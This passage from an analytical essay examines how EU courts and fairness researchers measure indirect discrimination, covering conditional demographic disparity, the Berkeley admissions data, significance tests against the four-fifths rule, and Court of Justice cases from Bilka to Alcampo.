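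Comparing D with A shows whether selection rates are equal. Suppose a university admits w women and m men and rejects x women and y men. Then A = w/(w + m) and D = x/(x + y). A and D are equal exactly when wy = xm, and the women's admission rate, w/(w + x), equals the men's, m/(m + y), under the same condition. If D is larger than A, women have the lower admission rate.

Conditional demographic disparity applies the same comparison within sets of people who share some legitimate attribute. For example, it could compare Black and white applicants to graduate school who have the same grade average. Wachter and colleagues credit the idea to Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders, who published it in 2013 as a test that a system passed or failed. Wachter and colleagues instead want to give judges a set of summary figures.

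They illustrate it with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which the statistician Peter Bickel and two co-authors analysed in 1975 because an associate dean feared a lawsuit. Across the university, 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants got in. Figures are public for six departments, which the university did not name. The rates and ratios below are calculated from the counts that Wachter and colleagues print.

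| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted | Women's rate ÷ men's | Women's share of admitted (A) | Women's share of rejected (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62.1% | 108 | 82.4% | 1.33 | 15% | 6% |
| B | 520 | 60.2% | 25 | 68.0% | 1.13 | 5% | 4% |
| C | 325 | 36.9% | 593 | 34.1% | 0.92 | 63% | 66% |
| D | 417 | 33.1% | 375 | 34.9% | 1.06 | 49% | 47% |
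| E | 191 | 27.7% | 393 | 23.9% | 0.86 | 64% | 68% |
| F | 373 | 5.9% | 341 | 7.0% | 1.19 | 52% | 47% |
| All six | 2,651 | 43.7% | 1,835 | 30.4% | 0.70 | 32% | 46% |

(Standard copies of this dataset have 353 men admitted to department B where Wachter and colleagues print 313. The correction would raise the men's overall rate to 44.5% and change nothing in the argument.)

Taken together, the six departments admitted women at 0.70 times the men's rate, well below four-fifths. Women were 46% of rejected applicants and 32% of those admitted, which is demographic disparity. There was no negative dominance, because women were less than half of those rejected. A court that checked only whether most rejected applicants were women would have found no problem.

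Within departments the gap mostly disappears or reverses. Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six, and in the other two they were behind by three or four percentage points. The overall gap arose because men and women applied to different departments. About half the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. To get one overall comparison, Wachter and colleagues average the departmental shares, weighting each department by its number of applicants. Women then make up 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected, a slight advantage.

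Almost all of the advantage in that average comes from department A. Without it, the weighted shares are both about 49%. Wachter and colleagues attribute department A's large gap to chance because few women applied there. But with 825 men and 108 women, chance alone would produce a gap of 20 points less than once in 10,000 times. Department A either favoured women or attracted unusually strong female applicants. It is also the only department that fails the four-fifths rule, because men's admission rate was 0.75 of women's. An enforcement agency that applied the rule to all six departments together would therefore suspect discrimination against women, but if it applied the rule to each department separately, it would suspect discrimination against men in department A.

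An average can also hide discrimination in opposite directions. If one branch of a company turned away women and another turned away men, the weighted shares could be equal even though both branches had discriminated. The average is useful only alongside the figures for each set of people.

The measure also works less well when groups are small. Wachter and colleagues imagine an employer who refuses to hire men with beards, at a time when 37% of British men had facial hair and 0.8% of the population of England and Wales were practising Sikhs. Sikhs would be about 2% of the men excluded and none of the men still eligible. D is larger than A, so the measure correctly shows a disparity, but the gap is only two percentage points. A judge would learn far more from the selection rates, because the rule excludes every Sikh who keeps a beard for religious reasons but leaves roughly six in ten other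 men eligible. Wachter and colleagues reject negative dominance because it gives less protection to smaller groups. Treating the gap between D and A as the size of the harm would bring that defect back, so a standard format should include selection rates as well.

### Who chooses the condition

The within-department comparison in the Berkeley case treats the choice of department as a legitimate explanation for the gap in admission rates. That is reasonable if the claim is that admissions staff preferred men, since staff in one department have no control over who applies to another. But a woman might instead challenge how the university distributes places, on the ground that it funds subjects popular with men more generously than subjects popular with women. Comparing applicants within departments would then exclude the effect of that funding before a judge had considered it, so she would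 need the overall rates of 43.7% and 30.4%.

The same thing can happen with screening software. The tool that selected 300 of 1,000 men and 120 of 500 women could have selected 40% of the applicants with an unbroken work history (280 of 700 men and 104 of 260 women) and one in fifteen of the rest (20 of 300 men and 16 of 240 women). Men and women would then have the same selection rate within each group, so conditional demographic disparity would be zero. The arithmetic would be the same if the groups were instead defined by experience that the job requires, and in that case the result would be a good defence. But if the attribute is the absence of a career break, and women more often take breaks to care for children, conditioning on it hides the discrimination.

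A badly chosen condition would have helped the employer in *Bilka*, which kept part-time workers out of its pension scheme. Men and women were equally excluded among part-time staff and equally admitted among full-time staff, so a comparison within each group would have shown no disparity.

Wachter and colleagues accept that courts must decide which conditions are reasonable, and they say the conditional figures for Berkeley supply a "justification". But justification is for the defendant to prove. If the calculation includes the defendant's preferred condition from the start, the claimant may never establish a presumption of discrimination, and the defendant would then not have to show that the condition serves a legitimate aim by necessary means. It would be safer to require the unconditional figures first and let the defendant put forward conditions as part of its defence.

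An auditor also cannot avoid the choice by trying every possible condition. Wachter and colleagues warn that a search over all combinations of attributes would find apparent bias even in a fair system. With 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Wachter and colleagues recommend testing a particular group in isolation only if there was convincing information, before anyone looked at the statistics, that the system was likely to be biased against that group.

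Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, tested the measure on three commonly used research datasets, covering criminal risk scores, incomes and law students. They trained prediction models with and without a constraint that pushed selection rates towards equality, and the constraint performed differently on each dataset. They showed that the calculation is feasible, but concluded that whether the resulting decisions would be fair in law depends on the case and on the legal justification.

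Any such measure also needs data that many companies do not hold. A company can compare outcomes by ethnic origin only if it records or infers people's ethnic origin. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that they are implicitly calling for companies to collect some of this information, and that this "is not a neutral request by any means".

### Why statistical significance cannot be the threshold

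Statistical significance can look like a way to get a cut-off without making a value judgement. A standard test compares two selection rates, p₁ and p₂, by calculating

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups and p is the selection rate for both groups together. The bottom half of the fraction estimates how much the gap would vary by chance if the groups really had the same prospects. By convention, a z above 1.96 is significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

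The trouble is that z grows with the number of people even when the rates stay the same.

| People compared | Selection rates | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 men and 500 women | 30% and 24% | 0.80 | 2.4 |
| 100 men and 50 women | 30% and 24% | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| 20 men and 20 women | 50% and 25% | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 men and 1,000,000 women | 50.0% and 49.8% | 0.996 | 2.8 |

If statistical significance were the threshold, the large company in the top row would have to justify its software, but a company a tenth of its size with the same rates would not. The employer that gave men twice the chance it gave women would not have to either, because it had only 40 applicants. Large platforms would nearly always fail such a test and small employers rarely would. An employer could also make a significant result less likely by reporting each vacancy separately.

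Significance does help with the narrower question of whether a gap reflects the system or the luck of one recruitment round. A ratio cannot tell these apart. If an employer filled 50 places by tossing a coin each time to choose between two equally large groups of applicants, the less successful group's rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's in about 48% of rounds. The Guidelines therefore make allowance for small numbers, and any European ratio would need to do so too.

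### What happens when the cut-off moves

In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), Wilson, Kang and colleagues measured how much a conclusion about hiring software can depend on the number chosen. They reused data from a 2024 study in which three language models ranked invented candidates for real job advertisements in nine occupations. The CVs were equally good, but the names on them suggested Black or white men or women. For one of the models, GritLM, Wilson and colleagues took the 50 highest-ranked candidates for each job and compared the selection rates of white men and Black men. They always divided the lower rate by the higher, so a ratio below 1 could mean a disadvantage for either group.

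The average ratio was 0.763 (95% confidence interval 0.759 to 0.768), and ratios for individual jobs ranged from 0.042 to 1. With a cut-off of 0.80 (four-fifths), the model's choices counted as discriminatory in 55.41% of the scenarios. With a cut-off of 0.666 (two-thirds), the share fell to 20.72%, although the model, the CVs and the rankings were the same. An auditor's choice between these two cut-offs would therefore determine whether they reported that the model usually discriminated.

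The lower cut-off came from a significance test, which is a poor source for a fixed ratio because the result depends on the number of candidates. Wilson and colleagues reasoned that, with 50 candidates, the smallest significant disparity is 20 selected against 30, a ratio of about 0.67. That holds for two groups of 50 with selection rates near one half. With 500 people in each group and similar rates, a ratio of about 0.88 would already be significant. A cut-off set this way would therefore be more lenient than four-fifths for a small employer and stricter for a large one.

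Their figures do not show that 0.67 is too low or 0.80 too high. Wilson and colleagues say that no empirical evidence currently shows that 0.80 represents unfairness better than 0.70 or 0.90 would. The 0.80 threshold remains in use because of legal precedent and tradition. A convention can still be useful, as speed limits and voting ages are, but supporters of 0.80 in Europe cannot justify it scientifically and would have to defend it as a decision about which disparities companies should have to explain.

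A standard measure could also close a gap that Wilson and colleagues found in published studies of fairness in hiring algorithms. Of the 28 sets of results they examined, 21 gave a single figure with no indication of how much it might vary. A ratio of 0.85 from 40 applicants is much weaker evidence than the same ratio from 40,000. A required format that included the selection rates, the number of people in each group and a confidence interval would let a judge see the difference, wherever the judge or the legislature set the threshold.

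## What percentages the Court has accepted and rejected

The Court of Justice has never announced a threshold for "particular disadvantage", but it could have been applying one without stating it. If the Court had always accepted claims above a certain percentage and rejected those below it, developers and claimants could infer the threshold from the case outcomes.

Most of the cases with usable figures concern part-time work. In these cases, an employer or legislature gives part-timers worse terms than full-timers, and a part-time worker argues that this harms women because most part-timers are women. The figure is usually women's share of part-time workers in one workforce or in the whole country.

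| Case and contested rule | Figure and what it measures | What the Court said about size | Who decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bilka* (1986): no company pension for part-timers | Women were 72% of staff and received 81.3% of the pensions | "A far greater number of women than men"; no percentage | German Federal Labour Court |
| *Rinner-Kühn* (1989): no sick pay for people on very short hours | Women were 89% of part-time workers in West Germany | "A far greater number of women than men" | Oldenburg Labour Court |
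| *Kowalska* (1990) and *Nimz* (1991): no severance grant, and slower pay progression, for part-timers | Women were 77.3% of part-time staff in the German public service | "Considerably lower percentage of men than of women" | Hamburg Labour Court |
| *Nolte* (1995): no compulsory insurance for minor jobs | Advocate General Léger thought that 60% women would probably be too little | Nothing about the 60% | The Court itself, which accepted the justification |
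| *Gerster* (1997): part-time service counts for less in promotion | Women were 87% of part-timers in the claimant's department | "Far more women than men" | Bavarian administrative court |
| *Seymour-Smith* (1999): no unfair dismissal claim before two years' service | 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition | Not, "on the face of it", a considerably smaller percentage of women | House of Lords |
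| *Schönheit* (2003): lower pensions for part-time officials | Women were 87.9% of part-time employees | Enough for a presumption | Frankfurt administrative court |
| *Brachner* (2011): no exceptional increase for small Austrian pensions | The rule excluded 57% of women and 25% of men | "Significantly higher percentage" of women | Austrian Supreme Court, after the Court had rejected the justifications offered |
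| *Elbal Moreno* (2012): part-timers had to contribute for longer to earn a Spanish pension | Women were at least 80% of part-time workers in Spain | "Far more women than men" | Barcelona labour court, after the Court had found no justification |
| *Villar Láiz* (2019): a reduction in part-timers' Spanish pensions | Women were 75% of part-time workers in Spain | Unlawful in so far as it put women at a particular disadvantage | Spanish regional high court |

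The table is much weaker evidence of a threshold somewhere between 60% and 75% than it first appears, because of how the Court used each figure. The apparent threshold arises because the Court did not call any composition share of 75% or more too small in these cases, and an Advocate General expressed doubts about the only lower share.

### Figures that nobody disputed

Léger treated *Rinner-Kühn* as a case in which the Court inferred discrimination from the figure of 89%, according to the Handbook on European non-discrimination law. But the parties never argued about that figure. A British case note, *Ingrid Rinner-Kuehn v Fww Spezial-Gebaudereinigung Gmbh and Co. Kg*, explains that the German labour court's question already assumed a considerable disparity, so the Court of Justice considered only whether the law was justified. The figure was also an approximation. The law withheld sick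 pay from people who worked no more than ten hours a week or 45 hours a month, whereas the 89% described part-time workers in general. The same note gives women's share of part-time workers as 62% in Italy and 54% in Denmark. The Court did not have to decide whether an identical law in either country would have raised a presumption of discrimination. Its ruling, the European Court of Justice's *Ingrid Rinner-Kühn v FWW Spezial-Gebäudereinigung GmbH & Co. KG* (1989), refers only to "a far greater number of women than men". (Older texts often use "European Court of Justice" for the Court of Justice.)

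The Court came closer to ruling on a percentage in *Gerster*. Hellen Gerster worked half-time for the Bavarian tax administration, which counted her service at two-thirds of the full-time rate when it ranked staff for promotion. She told the European Court of Justice (1997) that women were 87% of the part-timers in her department, and the Bavarian court found this figure representative of the whole state civil service. The Court held that "in a situation of that kind" such a rule in practice discriminated against women and was in principle unlawful, unless Bavaria could justify it. It therefore accepted 87% as enough, but did not say whether 70% would have been, or mention what share of the full-time civil servants were women.

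*Schönheit* adds little, because women's share in that case, 87.9%, is almost the same figure. The German rules at issue reduced part-time officials' pensions by more than their shorter hours could explain. According to the handbook, the Court accepted that the figure raised a presumption of discrimination. Women's share was higher still at Deutsche Telekom, where they were 95% of part-time staff in 1991, as the European Court of Justice noted in *Schröder*.

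The figures in *Kowalska* and *Nimz* are lower, and they show how much a composition share depends on whom one counts. According to the report of *Kowalska* on lagen.nu, a Swedish legal database, women made up 77.3% of part-time staff in the core German public service in 1987, 97.8% in the other public services, and 90.2% of part-timers who worked at least 20 hours a week. If the Court had applied a threshold of, say, 85%, the outcome would have depended on which figure it used. The Court required only that a "considerably lower percentage of men than of women" work part-time, according to the judgment on BAILII.

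*Villar Láiz* gives the weakest support for a 75% threshold, because the Court left the Spanish judges to decide whether the pension rule put women at a particular disadvantage. Léger's remark does not establish a lower limit of 60% either. In *Nolte*, the Court held that Germany's exclusion was justified even if it affected considerably more women than men, so it never had to decide whether 60% would have been enough.

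### The Court's words for size

The cases do not support reading the Court's phrases as a rough scale, on which "almost exclusively" means more than "far greater" and "far greater" means more than "considerably". In *Bilka*, the phrase in the case note *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz* is "a far greater number of women than men". In *Krüger*, about an annual bonus that a collective agreement denied to people in minor jobs, the summary of the European Court of Justice's *Andrea Kruger v Kreiskrankenhaus Ebersberg* (1999) has "a considerably higher percentage of women than men". In *Kording*, about part-timers who wanted exemption from the tax advisers' examination, the phrase on Lexploria is "far more women".

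The Court also varies its wording within a single judgment. In *Gerster* it defined indirect discrimination as a disadvantage to "far more women than men". Five paragraphs later, it said that rules need justifying if they affect "a greater number of women than men". In *Seymour-Smith* it used "considerably smaller percentage", "considerably higher percentage" and "far more women than men", apparently for the same standard. The judges would probably have used these phrases more consistently if they had meant a distinct level by each.

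Some of the phrases only describe the facts of a case. In *Helga Kutz-Bauer v Freie und Hansestadt Hamburg* (2003), the European Court of Justice considered a Hamburg scheme that let older public employees reduce their hours but excluded anyone who already qualified for a full state pension. At the age of 60, this exclusion applied "almost exclusively to women". The Court did not suggest that a rule with a less unequal effect would have been lawful.

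The Court has sometimes referred to the number of women harmed (a "far greater number") and sometimes to the percentage (a "considerably higher percentage"), without explaining which one a claimant has to show. The two measures can give different results. Where nine in ten employees are women, a rule that harms a tenth of each sex harms nine times as many women as men, even though the percentages are the same.

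### *Seymour-Smith* at the Court of Justice

The parties in *Seymour-Smith* argued directly about how large a disparity must be. Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez were dismissed in May 1991, each after about fifteen months in her job. Neither could claim for unfair dismissal, because a 1985 government order had raised the qualifying period from one year to two for employees of firms with at least 20 staff. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked for their employer long enough to meet the new condition.

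In *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999), the claimants' test was anything more than a minimal difference. The British government read the earlier cases as requiring "a markedly different impact", and the European Commission proposed statistical significance. The European Court of Justice adopted none of these tests and kept the phrase "considerably smaller percentage". It said the 1985 figures did not, "on the face of it", show such a difference.

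The Commission's test would probably have produced the opposite answer. The British figures came from national labour force surveys, and with these percentages, a survey of only 1,000 men and 1,000 women would give a z of about 4.3, far above the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. The Court did ask national judges to check that the statistics covered enough people and did not reflect chance or a short-term effect, but it treated these as conditions for using the figures, separate from the size of the gap.

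The Court then weakened its standard by allowing that a smaller gap could also point to discrimination if it stayed much the same for a long time. It did not say how much smaller the gap could be or how many years it had to last, and it left the national court to draw the conclusions. The formal ruling at the end of the judgment mentions only the "considerably smaller percentage".

### The House of Lords' decision

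The case returned to London. The parties had agreed on the figures for 1985 to 1993, and that the relevant year was 1991, when the two women lost their jobs. The second and third columns below give the agreed percentages, and the other percentages follow from them.

| Year | Men with two years' service | Women with two years' service | Gap in percentage points | Women's rate ÷ men's rate | Women's risk of exclusion ÷ men's risk |
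|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 77.4% | 68.9% | 8.5 | 0.89 | 1.38 |
| 1986 | 77.2% | 68.4% | 8.8 | 0.89 | 1.39 |
| 1987 | 75.3% | 67.1% | 8.2 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 1988 | 73.4% | 65.6% | 7.8 | 0.89 | 1.29 |
| 1989 | 72.0% | 63.8% | 8.2 | 0.89 | 1.29 |
| 1990 | 72.5% | 64.1% | 8.4 | 0.88 | 1.31 |
| 1991 | 74.5% | 67.4% | 7.1 | 0.90 | 1.28 |
| 1992 | 77.9% | 72.1% | 5.8 | 0.93 | 1.26 |
| 1993 | 78.4% | 74.1% | 4.3 | 0.95 | 1.20 |

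In the House of Lords' *Secretary of State For Employment, Ex Parte Seymour Smith and Another* (2000), three of the five judges held that the disparity was large enough to need justification. Lord Nicholls, giving the main majority opinion, placed the figures in "borderline country". For every ten men who qualified, nine women did. The gap had stayed remarkably constant from 1985 to 1990 and covered the entire national workforce. He did not think a court could dismiss such a gap as inconsiderable, and he warned against exaggerating the latitude the word "considerably" gives.

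Counsel had complained that the Court of Justice "wavered uncertainly" between a legal standard and the evidence needed to meet it. Lord Nicholls resolved this by keeping a single standard, a considerable disparity. On his reading, a smaller gap can count as considerable if it persists for many years.

Lord Slynn, with whom Lord Steyn agreed, reached the opposite conclusion. The Court of Justice had indicated that the 1985 gap was not considerable. By 1991 the gap was slightly narrower and the proportion of women who qualified was rising, so he found it odd that the same rule could have become discriminatory. He accepted that a smaller gap could count if it lasted, but thought it must still be significant.

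Lord Slynn's point has some force, because under the majority's approach two claimants with identical figures could get different answers depending on how long the rule had been in place. Counting duration is still defensible, because a one-year gap may reflect a recession or an unusual cohort of workers, while nearly the same gap over seven years probably doesn't, and more women lose protection in that time. The approach is harder to apply to software. A company that retrains its screening model every few months may never have a long run of figures for any one version, and could argue that each version starts a new record. A court would have to decide whether the contested rule was the individual model or the company's continuing practice of using such models.

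The lower courts had also disagreed, although they had essentially the same statistics. Two judges in the Divisional Court found the disparity less than considerable. The Court of Appeal called the question a most difficult one but found the disparity sufficient.

The claimants ultimately lost. The majority held that the government could reasonably have thought a longer qualifying period would encourage firms to recruit. It also held that six years was too little time to expect ministers to see whether the change had worked and then replace or repeal it. Lord Nicholls added that a government must monitor a measure that affects women more than men, and must do so more diligently when the disparity is greater. The size of the gap therefore still mattered after the claimants had passed the first stage. Personnel Today's *Sex bias ruling goes in favour of employers* (2000) reported that the decision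 ended an estimated 3,000 claims that had been waiting for it. The magazine attributed the result to unconvincing statistics, although most of the judges had found them adequate.

### Passing and failing the same test

The figures in *Seymour-Smith* give different ratios depending on whether one compares the workers who met the two-year service requirement or those who did not. In 1985, 68.9% of women and 77.4% of men qualified. The women's rate was 68.9 / 77.4 = 0.89 of the men's, so the rule passes the American four-fifths test, which uses a threshold of 0.80. But 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men did not qualify, which made women 31.1 / 22.6 = 1.38 times as likely to be without protection. If one applies the four-fifths test to these exclusion rates by dividing the men's rate by the women's, the result is 0.73 and the rule fails. It also fails on this measure every year until 1993.

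The American Guidelines use selection rates, so the result under them would be a pass. EU law has no such rule. The Court of Justice said the best approach was to compare the proportions of each sex who could and could not meet the condition, but it then discussed only those who could. Lord Nicholls noticed this and left open whether the figures for excluded people could be used in a suitable case. In the Divisional Court, McCullough J. did use them. He found that average exclusion rates of 35.6% for women and 26.0% for men did not differ considerably. Judges who agreed on the measure could therefore still have disagreed about the result.

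The House of Lords returned to the question in 2006, when a man who had lost his right to redundancy pay because of his age argued that the age limit disadvantaged men. According to the case note *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Rutherford and others*, the judges preferred to compare the people who kept the right. They reasoned that when almost everyone in both groups has it, a comparison of the few who don't is hard to take seriously. If 99% of women and 98% of men kept a right, men would be twice as likely to lose it, although only one more man in a hundred would be affected.

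That reasoning is sound for differences of one point, but it works less well when, for example, a lender approves 90% of men and 80% of women. The ratio of approval rates is 0.89, the same as in *Seymour-Smith*, but the lender refuses women twice as often as men (20% against 10%). A judge who treated 0.89 as the level at which the Court had doubts would miss the difference between the two cases.

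The Court of Justice also rejected the number of people affected as a sufficient measure, because it depends on how many men and women are in work. The Court of Appeal had been impressed that 370,000 fewer women qualified in 1985 than one would have predicted. Women were 39% of a workforce of 18.73 million, so about 620,000 more of them would have qualified at the men's rate. In a company with 500 women, the same percentages would mean a difference of about 43 people.

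### Why composition shares do not line up

The part-time cases present a further difficulty, because the same composition share can correspond to a very large disparity or to none. Let c be women's share of the people a rule harms, and w their share of everyone to whom the rule applies. If the rule harms H people out of N, a woman's risk of harm is cH / wN and a man's is (1 − c)H / (1 − w)N. Dividing the first by the second removes H and N:

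relative risk = [c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − w) / w]

If 80% of the people harmed are women, 4 women are harmed for every man. Where women are half of the workforce, a woman is therefore 4 times as likely as a man to be harmed. Where women are three-quarters of the workforce, there are 3 women for every man, so the relative risk falls to 4/3, or about 1.33.

| Women's share of those harmed | Women 40% of the workforce | Women 50% | Women 60% | Women 75% |
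|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.25 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 4.50 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 6.00 | 4.00 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 87% | 10.0 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 89% | 12.1 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

Any fixed threshold for the composition share would therefore treat like cases differently. A threshold of 75% would catch a rule that harmed men and women at the same rate in a workforce that was three-quarters female. In a workforce that was 40% female, it would miss a rule for which women made up 60% of those harmed, even though each woman was 2.25 times as likely as each man to be harmed.

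*Seymour-Smith* shows how much the measures can differ. Women were 39% of the workforce in 1985 and about 47% of those with less than two years' service. By the measure the Court had used for part-time work, the women's claim looks hopeless, since most of the people excluded were men. Yet three judges found the disparity sufficient. If women in that same workforce had made up 60% of those excluded, a share Léger considered inadequate, the rule would have excluded them at 2.3 times the men's rate.

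The part-time cases mostly avoided this problem because they concerned laws that covered a whole country. Women were never close to 89% of the German workforce, and the *Rinner-Kühn* case note observes that nobody was going to waste time suggesting they were. When a rule covers everyone in employment, w is usually near one half, so a composition share of 80% or more reliably indicates a large relative risk.

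A single employer's staff can have a very different sex ratio from the national population. Bilka belonged to a department store group with several thousand employees, according to Darmon (1985), in *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Darmon*, and 72% of Bilka's own staff were women. If 80% of the people harmed by a rule in that workforce were women, the relative risk would be only about 1.6. The applicants whom a screening tool ranks can be even less balanced. Nursing vacancies may attract almost only women and warehouse vacancies almost only men, so a developer who borrowed 80% from the part-time cases would be using a figure that made sense only for national populations.

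The figures in *Kowalska* can be partly converted into rates for women and men, because the report also gives women's share of full-time staff, 55.5%. The exact result depends on part-timers' share of all staff, which is missing. If that share was at most a third, a woman was between 2.0 and 2.7 times as likely as a man to work part-time. This disparity is much more modest than women's 77.3% share of part-time staff might suggest, but the Court was still willing to require a justification if the national court confirmed that the disparity was considerable.

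### What the figures support

Only *Brachner* and *Seymour-Smith* give the rate for each sex directly, so only these two can be compared on one scale. In *Brachner*, 57% of women and 25% of men missed the pension increase. The Court regarded the percentage of women as significantly higher. Women were 2.3 times as likely as men to miss the increase and 0.57 times as likely to receive it (43% against 75%). In *Seymour-Smith*, the corresponding ratios were 1.38 and 0.89, and the Court doubted that one year of such figures was enough.

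A judge who reads the cases together can reasonably conclude that women's risk of harm will normally raise a presumption of discrimination if it is more than twice men's, but probably will not if it is about a third higher, unless the difference has lasted for years. The American figure of 0.80 falls in the wide gap between these two points, but so do 0.70 and 0.85, and the judgments give no reason to prefer one over the others. Even the two points are uncertain, because they come from cases about a state pension and a dismissal law, and a national court could distinguish either from a case about a recruitment tool.

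A reference that could settle the matter would need facts these cases lacked. The national court would have to report both groups' selection rates among everyone subject to the rule, and the ratio of those rates would have to be between 0.6 and 0.9. It would help if the rule were recent, so that the Court could not rely on the disparity's persistence, and if the parties disagreed about the size of the disparity as well as the justification. The national court would then ask whether that disparity was enough for a presumption of discrimination and whether to compare the people selected or the people excluded.

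A yes or no answer on those facts would only show whether one more percentage is sufficient. To create a general threshold, the Court would also have to choose a measure of disparity, state the figure at which a presumption of discrimination normally arises, and say how far a long-lasting disparity lowers that figure. Even a clear question might not produce a number, since the House of Lords asked for "the legal test" in 1997 and the Court answered in words without giving a figure. The Court could also reject a general threshold by holding that the size of the disparity is a question of fact for national judges and that EU law sets no minimum beyond excluding trivial or accidental differences.

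## Which groups are compared, and in which population

A selection-rate ratio compares two groups within the same larger set of people. The ratio can change if a court changes the groups or the larger set, so a threshold such as 0.80 would mean little unless the law also settled who belongs in the comparison. The directives do not specify this. The Court of Justice has recommended a method and set some limits, and national courts decide the rest case by case.

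### The method the Court prefers

In *Seymour-Smith*, the European Court of Justice said that the "best approach" was to compare the proportions of men who can and cannot meet the condition with the same proportions for women. Later judgments state the method more briefly. The national court takes everyone to whom the rule applies and compares the proportion of men affected with the proportion of women affected.

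Because the method uses rates within each sex, a court needs figures for only one of the two outcomes. If 30% of women and 20% of men fail a test, then 70% and 80% pass it. To convert a composition share, such as women's share of those who fail, the court would also need to know women's share of everyone who took the test.

Wachter and colleagues show that the Court has often departed from its own method. In *Gerster* and *Bilka* it looked only at the people the rule disadvantaged, although statistics on the advantaged group were available. Its discussion in *Seymour-Smith* was also one-sided, but this mattered less because the Court had a rate for each sex.

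Wachter and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary company that rejects candidates "at equal rates across ethnicity and gender" but hires only white men. This is impossible as worded, because equal rejection rates mean equal hiring rates, but it can happen if the groups make up equal *shares* of the people rejected. Suppose 130 white men, 100 white women, 100 minority men and 100 minority women apply, and the company hires 30 of the white men and nobody else. Each group then makes up a quarter of the 400 people rejected, so a court that looked only at those shares would see nothing wrong, even though the company rejected 77% of the white men and 100% of everyone else.

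### How far the rule reaches

Under this method, a court must decide who counts as "the workforce", the applicants or the customers. According to Wachter and colleagues, the Court held in *Allonby* (2004) that the contested rule determines the "category of persons who may be included in the comparison".

Debra Allonby was a part-time lecturer at an English college. According to *Reliance on the principle of equal treatment is not possible* (2003), a Court of Justice press release on the Advocate General's opinion, the college terminated the employment of its part-time lecturers, most of whom were women, and then bought in their services. Allonby now worked through another company, ELS, for lower pay, and wanted to compare herself with a male lecturer whom the college still employed full-time. Personnel Today reports that the Court refused the comparison because the college and ELS were not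 the same employer. The pay difference had no "single source", meaning that no single body was responsible for it.

The Advocate General had treated the teachers' pension scheme separately. The scheme excluded lecturers who taught under contracts for services, which he thought could be indirect discrimination if it appeared to affect appreciably more women than men. The relevant group for that rule was teachers the scheme could cover, whichever college they worked for. The same woman could therefore be in a small comparison group for her pay and a much larger one for her pension.

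*Allonby* concerned pay, and it is uncertain how far the requirement of a single source extends to recruitment. If it does, it could affect claims about software that several employers use. For example, ten employers might buy the same screening tool and each set its own pass mark. A rejected applicant might want to pool the results of all ten, perhaps because each employer had too few applicants for reliable figures. The applicant would then have to argue that the vendor was the source of the inequality, and the vendor could reply that the employers made the rejections.

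In *Voß* (2007), a German regulation set a lower hourly rate for teachers' overtime than for their normal hours. Ursula Voß, a civil servant, taught part-time for the state of Berlin. When she taught extra classes, she earned less than a full-time teacher who worked the same number of hours. Wachter and colleagues write that the Court rejected statistics on part-time work in Berlin because the regulation applied throughout Germany. The Court of Justice's press release on the case, *A lower rate of remuneration for overtime than for 'normal working hours'* (2007), states more mildly that the national court had to consider all the teachers subject to the legislation to determine whether the difference in treatment affected considerably more women than men.

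Regional figures are suitable where the rule is regional. In *Gerster*, the German court accepted figures for the Bavarian civil service because the promotion rule covered only Bavarian civil servants. By the same reasoning, if a company uses one model to screen applicants in all its European offices, the figures should cover all those offices. An applicant with figures only for Berlin would have to show that they were representative or that the Berlin office applied its own rule, such as a higher pass mark.

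National figures can also cover too many people. Lourdes Cachaldora Fernández challenged how Spanish law treated gaps in contributions when calculating invalidity pensions. She argued that the law harmed part-time workers, most of whom were women. The Court of Justice of the European Union replied that the law applied only to those who had a gap in their contributions after part-time work, during the eight years before the event that caused the invalidity. General statistics on all part-time workers therefore could not show whether the law harmed more women than men.

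The comparison also depends on when the population is measured. Wachter and colleagues note that a court may assess a law as it stood when the legislature adopted it or when it affected the claimant, and the sex ratio of part-time workers may have changed in between. If a model has been retrained, both the mix of applicants and the model's decision rule may have changed.

### A figure of 90% that proved nothing

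In *Alcampo and Others* (2025), case C-584/23, the Court of Justice applied the same reasoning to a much more striking figure. A Spanish supermarket cashier had reduced her working hours to care for a child under 12, as Spanish law allowed. In 2019 she had an accident at work that eventually left her permanently incapacitated. The authorities based her pension on her salary at the time, €8,341 a year, instead of the full-time equivalent of €16,236. She sued in Barcelona, claiming indirect sex discrimination under Directive 79/7, which covers state social security. Between 2020 and 2022, 224,513 workers in Spain had reduced their hours in this way without interruption, and 202,403 of them (90.15%) were women.

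That share is higher than the figures in *Gerster*, *Schönheit* or *Rinner-Kühn*, but the Court held that it did not establish a particular disadvantage, because it did not describe the people whom the pension rule harmed. The rule also affected workers who had reduced their hours for reasons other than childcare, and of all the workers on reduced hours, it harmed only those whom an accident incapacitated during that time. Spain's government and social security institute added that workers who reduced their hours for childcare had full protection for the first two years, so the rule could harm them only from the third year. The statistics did not isolate this group or give the proportions of male and female workers who would be at a disadvantage.

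This standard is hard to meet. If men and women who reduced their hours for childcare were equally likely to have an accident, women would be about 90% of those harmed in that group too. But to prove this, the claimant would need figures on accidents among people on reduced hours, excluding the protected first two years. There may be few such accidents in a year, and the Court also tells national courts to check that statistics do not reflect chance. A claimant may therefore have to choose between a large population that does not fit the rule and a small one that fits it but gives unreliable figures.

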